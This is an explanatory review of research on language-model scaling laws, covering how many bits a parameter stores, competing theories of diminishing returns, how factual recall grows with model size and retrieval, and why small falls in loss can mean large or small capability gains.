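The estimate is roughly compatible with the results in bits. If the answer to a typical Wikidata question were one of a million equally likely values, it would carry 20 bits, and the database would hold 300 billion bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate for 100 exposures, storing it would take 300 billion parameters. The remaining threefold difference could come from the stricter test of exact recall, or from values that carry more than 20 bits.

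Longer training would bring the size needed below a trillion parameters, because capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes. The estimate also extrapolates the line to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one that Lu and colleagues trained.

The number of facts can also misrepresent the amount of information. A reversed fact adds little, because someone who knows which person represents a company can work out which company that person represents. But when Lu and colleagues trained models on facts in both directions, the reversed facts took up about as much capacity as unrelated ones. Only closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, took up less.

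### The smallest transformer that memorises everything

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report a result that seems to contradict the proportional relation. They looked for the smallest single-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. Each fact linked one entity to another, in the way that "capital of" links "Paris" to "France". They tuned the training settings separately for every dataset and allowed up to 40,000 exposures.

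They found that the width needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

width = 2.756 × ln(facts + 80.6) − 10.09

Once there are many facts, doubling their number adds only about 2 to the width. The researchers conclude that large language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier studies suggest. They attribute the earlier linear results to short training and poor tuning.

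However, width is not the same as size. Every entity in these experiments has its own token, and every token needs its own row in the embedding table. The table therefore grows with the number of entities, and the formula for width doesn't show this. The researchers give the full count as well:

| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the table | All parameters | Bits stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
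| 780 | 9 | 1,100 | 3,500 | 6,300 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,700 | 32,500 | 68,800 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,600 | 321,000 | 700,000 | 2.18 |

In the last row, the embedding table holds 99% of the parameters. Dividing the stored bits by only the other 1% would give 152 bits per parameter, which is not comparable with the figures of 2 and 3.6. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits for all datasets with at least 1,560 facts. This is close to the result for biographies, even though the models and data are very different.

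The agreement does not depend on the huge table. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and raising the number of relations from 1 to 96. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, that is about 2.2 bits per parameter with the most entities and 1.8 with the fewest, when the table held only a quarter of the parameters.

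The total number of parameters can't keep growing only logarithmically with the amount of information stored. By the counting argument, a 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits of random facts, however well the model is trained. At a fixed precision, the number of parameters must eventually grow at least in proportion to the information.

The criticism of earlier training methods is still partly valid. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed to be much wider than with full tuning. Full tuning also let the models use less width for symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" implies the reverse, but limited tuning produced no such saving. Lu's models may therefore have failed to save space on reversed facts partly because of how they were trained, though the two tasks are not identical.

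### How small the tested models were

Within the tested range, capacity in bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The tested models range from a few thousand parameters in the study by Basareh and colleagues, through 20 million for the random strings, to about 500 million for the biographies and company facts. A trillion-parameter model would be 2,000 times larger than the largest of these.

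Slightly larger models provide some indirect evidence. Morris and colleagues tested how well an outsider can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. They expected the score to depend on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset, and fitted a formula to small models on that basis. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sizes of dataset, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with 124 million parameters, the middle prediction was further off, at 0.75 against a measured 0.66.

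None of these experiments measured how many facts a released model has learned from ordinary text. Stored knowledge can also grow in proportion to model size without the loss falling in proportion, because some facts appear in text far more often than others.

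## Why do returns diminish if storage grows in proportion to size?

Doubling a model's parameters roughly doubles the number of facts it can store, but predicting text requires some facts and skills constantly and others almost never. If a model learns the most useful ones first, each added parameter stores as much as the last but improves fewer predictions. This is the simplest explanation for diminishing returns. Other explanations involve overlap between the things a model stores, or the way words depend on each other over long distances. Nobody has yet shown which explanation accounts for the loss curves of large models.

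### From the frequency of items to the error

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied one of the simplest learners that can produce a power law. Each training example consists of an item and its label, such as a word and its category, and an item always has the same label. The learner memorises every pair it sees, so it makes a mistake only when the next item is new.

If an item has probability p, the chance that it hasn't appeared in D examples is (1 − p)^D. The expected error is the chance of meeting an item that has not appeared before:

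error = sum over all items k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

Suppose the probability of the kth most common item is proportional to k^−(1+α), a pattern called a Zipf distribution. After D examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a probability above 1/D and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary is at an item number proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The items beyond number k make up a share of all examples proportional to k^−α, so the error is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.35, the exponent is −0.26, and ten times as many examples reduce the error to 55% of its previous value.

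The result depends on the long tail of rare items. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the probabilities fall exponentially from one item to the next, the error falls as 1/D, which is much faster than language-model loss falls. Hutter also tried the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appeared only once. The error followed a power law reasonably well at first, then fell faster as the finite list of words began to run out.

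Hutter's argument is only about the amount of data, and he explicitly left model size aside.

### From stored items to model size

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same idea to size. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The argument has four steps:

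1. Each prediction depends on at most one item. The probability that it depends on the kth most useful item is k^−(1+α)/ζ(1+α), where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k and makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. The average loss on a prediction is a if the model has stored the item and b if it hasn't.
3. The model learns the items in order of usefulness. After n items, its loss is therefore a + (b − a) × the share of predictions that need a later item. That share is approximately n^−α/(α × ζ(1+α)).
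4. Every item takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to N.

The excess loss, L − a, is then proportional to both n^−α and N^−α, so it is a power law in what the model has stored and in its size.

An α of 0.35 matches the size exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The sum ζ(1.35) is about 3.46, which gives:

| Items stored | Predictions that need an unstored item | The last stored item helps one prediction in |
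|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 870,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 19 million |

In this example, storage stays equally efficient as the model grows, since ten times the parameters always hold ten times the items. But the 9,000 items added in the first step are needed for 4.1% of predictions, while the 90,000 added in the second are needed for 1.8%. The average item added in the second step is therefore needed 22 times less often. If a missing item adds 2 nats to the loss on each prediction that needs it, the excess loss falls from 0.15 to 0.07 and then 0.03 nats.

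Michaud and colleagues also derive an exponent for data. If a model must see an item some fixed number of times to learn it, Hutter's reasoning gives an exponent of α/(1+α).

### How well the assumptions hold up

Some of the assumptions can change without spoiling the result. A model probably has a higher loss on a missing rare item than on a missing common one, because a model that falls back on overall frequencies gives rare answers a very low probability. Michaud and colleagues found that this multiplies part of the excess loss by the logarithm of n. With α = 0.35, a tenfold increase in items then leaves about 54% of the excess loss when starting from 1,000 items and 53% when starting from 10,000, instead of 45%. Over a limited range, this would look like an ordinary power law with a lower exponent.

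Researchers tested whether the mechanism can work in a neural network by building an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as size increased. The exponents only roughly matched the theory. With α = 0.4, for example, the loss should have fallen with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45.

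The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues scored Pythia models on about 10 million tokens and compared each token's loss across model sizes. On a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many items, each helping a little. They also acknowledge that learning may be gradual, and that some of the sudden drops may be noise because each size was trained only once.

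They then looked for the items in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on each token. If the same changes affect the loss on two tokens in the same way, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both. Grouping tokens by this similarity produced many clusters that made sense, including one for predicting the next number in a sequence.

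If the theory is right, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −(1+α). The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the expected slope was −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two slopes compatible. On the artificial problem, their method gave a slope of −1.1, but the true slope was −1.4.

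The agreement is therefore weak evidence, because a slope of −1.24, give or take 0.2, allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take over 30 million times as many parameters at the lower end, and about 5 times as many at the upper end. The expected slope is doubtful too, because the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit without a floor. The expected slope would be about −1.16 with the floor added in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, and −1.35 with the Chinchilla exponent. The slope measured from the clusters is too imprecise to distinguish between these values.

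The relation between the size and data exponents is a sharper test of the theory. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a size exponent of 0.34 and a data exponent of 0.28. From that size exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25. Michaud and colleagues took this as slight support for their theory, though they found the evidence across many studies too messy to settle the matter. The corrected Chinchilla fit removes that support, since its size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory predicts size exponents well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

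It is also unclear what the items are. They can't just be words. In ordinary text the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often, so α is close to 0. The predicted size exponent would then be close to 0 as well, and larger models would hardly improve. The items must have a steeper frequency curve than words, but nobody has measured that curve precisely.

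The items are also unlikely to be independent. A model can't learn to add fractions before it can add whole numbers. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an artificial language with layers of hidden rules, where the error follows an S-shaped curve rather than a power law as the training data grows.

### When stored items overlap

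The frequency argument assumes that a model stores an item perfectly or not at all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts instead from the possibility that a model stores everything, but imprecisely.

A network represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network's width. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A network with six concepts and three dimensions can either represent three of them without overlap and leave out the rest, or represent all six with directions that overlap. The second arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that activating one concept also slightly activates the others.

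When many directions share a space of width m, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about 1/√m, or 1/64 for a width of 4,096. The added error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and reconstructs the list, varying how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept the common features and dropped the rare ones. The loss therefore depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, as in Michaud's theory, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency patterns. The exponent rose clearly above 1 only when the frequencies fell more steeply than about k^−1.5.

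They then examined four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The final layer of a language model holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^−0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count N is proportional to m^2.52, where m is the width, so an exponent of 0.91 for width becomes 0.91/2.52 = 0.36 for parameters. An exact 1/m law would give 0.40, and the corrected Chinchilla fit has 0.348. On this account, returns diminish because doubling the width halves the interference but takes 5.7 times as many parameters.

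The match is good, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the overlap measurements describe only the final layer and don't identify what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. The review recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the features.

Width alone can't explain the loss, though. Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer model was nearly three times as wide as a 48-layer model of about the same size, so it should have had less than half the interference, yet it only came close to the 48-layer model's loss. Something else, presumably having fewer layers, must have cancelled most of the advantage of width. Liu and colleagues account for this with a separate loss that depends on depth. They argue that the two losses should be similar in size in well-proportioned models, but they did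 not measure the depth part. They also note that public models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, so the relation with width may matter less in that range.

### How far back a model can look

The theory in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text.

The first is the correlation between tokens, which falls as n^−β for tokens n places apart. (This β is not the data exponent in the Chinchilla equation.) A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than the random variation, which shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens. Setting n^−β equal to D^(−1/2) gives the greatest distance at which correlations can be detected, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).

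The second measurement is how much earlier text helps. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its final value as n^−γ. If a model quickly learns to use everything within its useful distance, most of the remaining excess loss comes from tokens farther back. Inserting the distance into n^−γ gives:

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
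|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For WikiText, a model trained on ten times the data can use context about 3.4 times as long, but 72% of the excess loss remains.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the measured exponents were broadly consistent with the predictions. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each number of preceding tokens. When they rescaled these curves using only γ and β, the curves almost coincided. Such an overlap is less likely to occur by chance than a match between two slopes.

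The theory has fewer free choices than the others because both exponents come from the text, although estimating γ requires a trained model. But the useful distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while modern models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. The theory also does not yet explain the best-known data curve, since the exponents it predicts are about half, or less than half, of the 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

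### Do the power laws have to come from the text?

The frequency and language-statistics theories both derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the text. The researchers trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each step, the walk moved to a randomly chosen neighbour. The researchers placed the links at random, so the frequencies of the points and steps did not follow a power law.

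The loss still followed a power law with a floor. Measured by average squared error, this curve fitted the fall in loss with model size nearly 7 times better than an exponential curve did, and the fall with data 24 times better. The data curve likely has this shape because the next step is uncertain, so a model must estimate the probability of each step from repeated examples. The error of such an estimate falls as a power of the number of examples, even if there are few things to learn.

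The exponents were much higher than for language, however. The researchers went on to train on sequences that were progressively closer to real text:

| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
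| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The loss can therefore follow a power law even if the data does not. But the structure of the text seems to affect how quickly returns diminish. Halving the excess loss takes about twice as many parameters with a size exponent of 1.03, and four times as many with an exponent of 0.5.

The results are hard to reconcile with simple versions of either size theory. The token pairs have a long tail of rare cases, yet their size exponent is almost the same as for the random walks. And if interference alone set the exponent, changing the text should not have halved it. However, the experiments used very small models, and training settings also matter. In separate runs with more conventional settings, the size exponent for web text was 0.35.

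### Which part of the loss falls?

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, took a different approach and split the loss itself into parts. They ranked all tokens by the probability the model gave them and noted the position of the correct one. They then grouped the predictions by that position and wrote the loss as an exact sum:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

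Suppose a model ranks the correct token first in 80% of cases, giving it a geometric mean probability of 0.7, and second in the other 20%, giving it a geometric mean probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.607 nats, which is the sum of three terms. Error-entropy measures how widely the correct token's rank is spread, and it equals the entropy of an 80–20 split, or 0.500 nats. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of the two means, ln 0.9, and subtracting it adds 0.105 nats. Self-alignment compares the 80–20 split with the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2, which is about 78–22, so it adds only 0.001 nats.

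Across 32 models, error-entropy fell steadily with size, while the other two parts of the loss showed no consistent trend. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law, and that the total loss departs from one as the other parts take up a larger share.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With all the models pooled, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text and 84% of the variation in total loss. On C4, a power law fit total loss better than error-entropy for two of the three model families. A floor would by itself bend the line, and none of the fits included one.

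Error-entropy must also have a floor. Suppose one word follows a phrase 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time. An ideal predictor ranks the correct word first 60% of the time and second otherwise, so its error-entropy is 0.673 nats. Its total loss is also 0.673 nats, the lowest any model can achieve. A pure power law for error-entropy would eventually fall below this limit, as would one for total loss.

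The split shows that larger models improve mainly by ranking the right token higher rather than by adjusting their probabilities. It doesn't explain why the improvement slows down, so it is compatible with any of the theories above.

### Which explanations can hold together?

Interference concerns model size, Hutter's argument and the theory of useful distance concern data, and Michaud's theory covers both. A theory about size and a theory about data can both be right, because the Chinchilla equation has separate terms for model size and data. Interference could explain why a narrow model trained on unlimited text doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, and the theory of useful distance could explain why a large model trained on little text doesn't reach it either.

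Michaud's theory and interference compete more directly. For a given set of features, a model can't both leave out the rare ones and store them all with some overlap. But interference could apply to tokens and Michaud's theory to facts. A vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens, and a model can find a direction for each of them. The world contains far more facts than any model can store, so a model may have to leave most of them out. The size-related loss would then be the sum of two power laws, and the one with the smaller exponent would dominate in very large models.

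If missing items cause most of the loss, a larger model should start to recall rare facts that a smaller model lacks. If interference causes most of it, the larger model's predictions should improve slightly on almost all tokens. The gradual improvement on most tokens in the Pythia models fits interference better, but average loss is a poor guide to rare facts because they affect so few tokens.

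## How does factual recall in real models grow with size?

Larger released models answer more factual questions from memory, including more about facts that rarely appear in text. On tests whose facts range from common to rare, the score rises by a roughly fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. This log-linear rise is compatible with storage that grows in proportion to model size, because the shape of the curve depends on which questions the test includes.

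### Rare facts need larger models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how often a model's training text mentions a fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the 300 of these documents they checked by hand contained information relevant to the question.

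The largest model in the public BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Size also mattered for common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test the effect of relevant documents more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

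Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern when they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger model could recall less famous papers.

A fact can be rare in text even if its subject is famous. A text that mentions a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom says when it opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions that included the names and founding years of places and institutions. The models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right for obscure places and institutions, and 73% and 47% for prominent ones, though the prominent group had only 39 questions.

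The theory of missing items predicts that larger models recall rare facts better, but interference could also explain this. Smith and colleagues assume that a model recalls a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than the noise from overlapping facts. A larger model has less noise, so it would recall rarer facts under this assumption as well.

### How much a tenfold increase adds

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size, with an R² of 0.98. Extending this trend, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. In their introduction, they give 10¹⁵ as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy. Neither number is a useful forecast, because the line is so shallow that small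 changes in its slope or in the target accuracy greatly change the estimate, and because BLOOM is a multilingual family that they tested only in English.

Smith and colleagues' newer study includes the frequency of the topic as well as the size of the model. An automated service compared each reference with bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Together these gave a quality score from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

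quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The formula gives these scores for the rarest topic in the study, preventing school dropout in rural areas, and for one of the most common, climate change:

| Parameters | Rare topic (32 works) | Common topic (1.2 million works) |
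|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality between combinations of model and topic, and size alone explains 42%. Averaged over topics, quality rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for each tenfold increase in parameters in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The figure for Qwen3 was 0.37, but it comes from only three models, and the smallest invented nearly all its references.

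The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. Their rounded published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to a model around a hundred times larger than any in the fit.

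These scores probably overstate how much a model knows about each topic, because every model chose its own references and could keep to the best-known papers. One of the authors co-founded the company that checks the references. The other authors, without him, tested the service against human ratings, and it never marked a fabricated reference as real.

Li's test covers a wider range of model sizes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and the score is the average percentage of correct answers across the tiers. The 93 models tested were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and had from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fitted to score against the logarithm of model size rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91.

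### Why the line is straight

An invented example shows how a model with ten times the parameters could store ten times as many facts but score only 16 points higher. Suppose there are 10 million facts, and the frequency of the kth most common one is proportional to k^−1.35, as in the earlier example of stored items. Five models each store the most common facts, and each model stores ten times as many as the one before. The table shows their scores on three tests.

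| Facts stored | Equal numbers of questions from each tenfold range of rank | Every fact equally likely | Facts chosen as often as text needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.01% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 1 million | 86% | 10% | 99.6% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first test has as many questions about facts ranked 1,001 to 10,000 as about facts ranked 10,001 to 100,000, so each tenfold increase in storage adds the same 14 points. Because frequency is a power of rank, the questions are also spread evenly over the logarithm of frequency. For the same models, the score on the second test is proportional to storage, and the score on the third seems to have almost stopped rising.

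Li explains the straight line differently, arguing that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. That is wrong for a power law. If the kth most common fact appears 1/k as often as the most common one, halving the cutoff doubles the number of facts above it. Logarithmic growth would also contradict Li's premise that the number of facts a model can store is proportional to its size.

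A second part of Li's explanation holds up better. Accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve as size increases, and seven such curves with staggered midpoints add up to nearly a straight line. However, the midpoints must be spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of size, which Li's method of building the tiers ensured.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using a ladder of six models. Five have known sizes of 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and questions that no model answers correctly form the seventh tier. Li dropped questions that a smaller model answered correctly but a larger one missed.

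By this design, the 0.5-billion-parameter model should answer the questions in one of the seven tiers, or 14% of the total, and the 1,000-billion-parameter model those in five, or 71%. A straight line fitted to the expected scores of the five models with known sizes has an R² of 0.99 and rises by 17 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with a measured slope of 15.9 points. The choice of ladder therefore largely determined the line's slope and straightness before any other model took the test.

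The mix of questions matters just as much. For each tenfold increase in model size, the gain within a single tier ranges from 2 points in the seventh tier to 30 in the fourth, and the overall slope is the average of the seven tiers' slopes. A test of only fourth-tier questions would have shown a gain almost twice as large.

The other 88 models were not used to sort the questions, and most of them lie close to the line, so they are still evidence that size predicts recall fairly well, even across developers. But the slope doesn't measure how quickly knowledge grows, and it can't be compared with the slopes from Smith and colleagues' test, which uses different questions and scoring.

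### Estimating size from recall

Li designed the test to estimate the size of models from their scores when developers keep the size secret. The estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size for 72% of the open-weight models left out of the fit. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

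Even this range assumes that a model answers whenever it can. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters and that the older Opus 4.5 has 892 billion. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, and Li attributes the lower estimate to the newer model refusing more often.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a single-author preprint from Pine AI, and its first version had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they did not trust either.

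Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 flawed questions. The relation between size and recall still held after these changes, but the estimates for individual closed models deserve little weight.

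### Total or active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, total parameter count predicted recall better than the number of parameters active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Smith and colleagues also found that these models followed roughly the same trend as dense ones when compared by total parameter count.

The difference in R² exaggerates the advantage of the total parameter count. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² even if the underlying relation is just as close. In the first version of Li's data, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. The evidence still favours the total count, as do Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments.

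### Does recall per parameter improve over time?

On many tests, new small models match much larger old ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, describes this trend using capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's test results. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding that density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open models.

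Li tested whether factual recall follows the same trend, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li used a density doubling time of 3.5 months, which implies that scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalyzed the data from the first version of Li's study with several adjustments, such as allowing for differences between developers, and also found no clear improvement.

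The result doesn't rule out a slow gain. The upper end of Li's 95% interval is about 4 points a year, the same gain as from making a model 1.8 times larger. That is far below the elevenfold increase in effective size that the densing law implies. If newer open-weight models also refuse more questions, the scores could understate improvement in what they have stored.

Li found the same contrast in developers' published results. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores. A better training method can teach a small model to reason more effectively, but the model still has to store arbitrary facts such as dates.

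Li goes too far in saying that this falsifies the densing law. The law describes results on widely used benchmarks, and Sturb and LawrenceC note that it was not meant to cover factual recall. They also doubt the law itself, partly because developers may just have spent more compute on training small models. Both findings can be true, since the law is mostly about skills and the recall result is mostly about stored facts.

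### The claim that knowledge stops growing

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports that scores on knowledge tasks barely improve with size in two older model families, OPT and Pythia. OPT's accuracy stayed at 19–20% as the model grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while its loss on the same questions fell by 31%. Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 or 2 billion parameters adds little on such tasks.

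The evidence doesn't support a ceiling on factual recall. The "knowledge" questions were 250 mathematics problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and they require calculation and proof more than memory. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Models that score below this at every size either can't do the task or can't handle its format, which is different from reaching a ceiling.

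The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU before any alteration. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a very small sample. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and acknowledges the result may not apply to other designs.

In a controlled comparison, however, growth in factual recall showed no sign of stopping at 1 or 2 billion parameters. Rotaru (2026), in *NEUROGRAF v1*, trained five models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters on the same 131 billion tokens of Romanian text, so differences in training data can't explain the results. Knowledge of Romanian facts and culture grew substantially with size, although the 6-billion-parameter model answered only slightly more questions on Romanian subjects correctly than the 3.2-billion-parameter model (69.9% compared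 with 67.4%).

### What retrieval changes

All these results concern models that answer from memory. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the question, so the model can read a fact it never stored.

Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models of up to 20 billion parameters a 300-word passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had, which reversed the models' usual pattern. This is close to a best case, because the researchers had already found the right passage.

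They then used an ordinary keyword search to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models still did better than when answering from memory at every level of rarity, with the largest gains on rare facts. Adding more training text is less promising, because the researchers expected a fivefold increase to bring only small gains, and the five text collections they compared covered largely the same facts.

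With retrieval, a model's ability to answer a question about a rare fact depends less on its size and more on whether a document states the fact and the search finds it. Retrieval reduced the disadvantage for rare facts but did not eliminate it, because Kandpal and colleagues' search program was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for them.

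## Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in capability?

The same small fall in loss can bring a large gain on one task and almost none on another. Loss is an average over every token in a text, but the score on a task may depend on a few tokens, or on getting a long series of steps right. Researchers can therefore predict a model's loss well and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do.

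### An average over every token

Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum. If a larger model raises the probability of these tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, their loss falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. That is less than a sixth of the standard error of the estimated loss floor in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The same fall in the average could come from slightly better predictions of every word, which no arithmetic test would detect.

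A test score can also stay the same while the loss falls. In a multiple-choice test, the model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.40, the loss on the answer falls by 1.8 nats but the score is still zero.

The relation between loss and capability is steeper for long answers. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is pⁿ. This equals e^(−n × loss), where the loss is the average over those n tokens.

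| Accuracy per token | Loss on these tokens (nats) | All 10 tokens right | All 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% |
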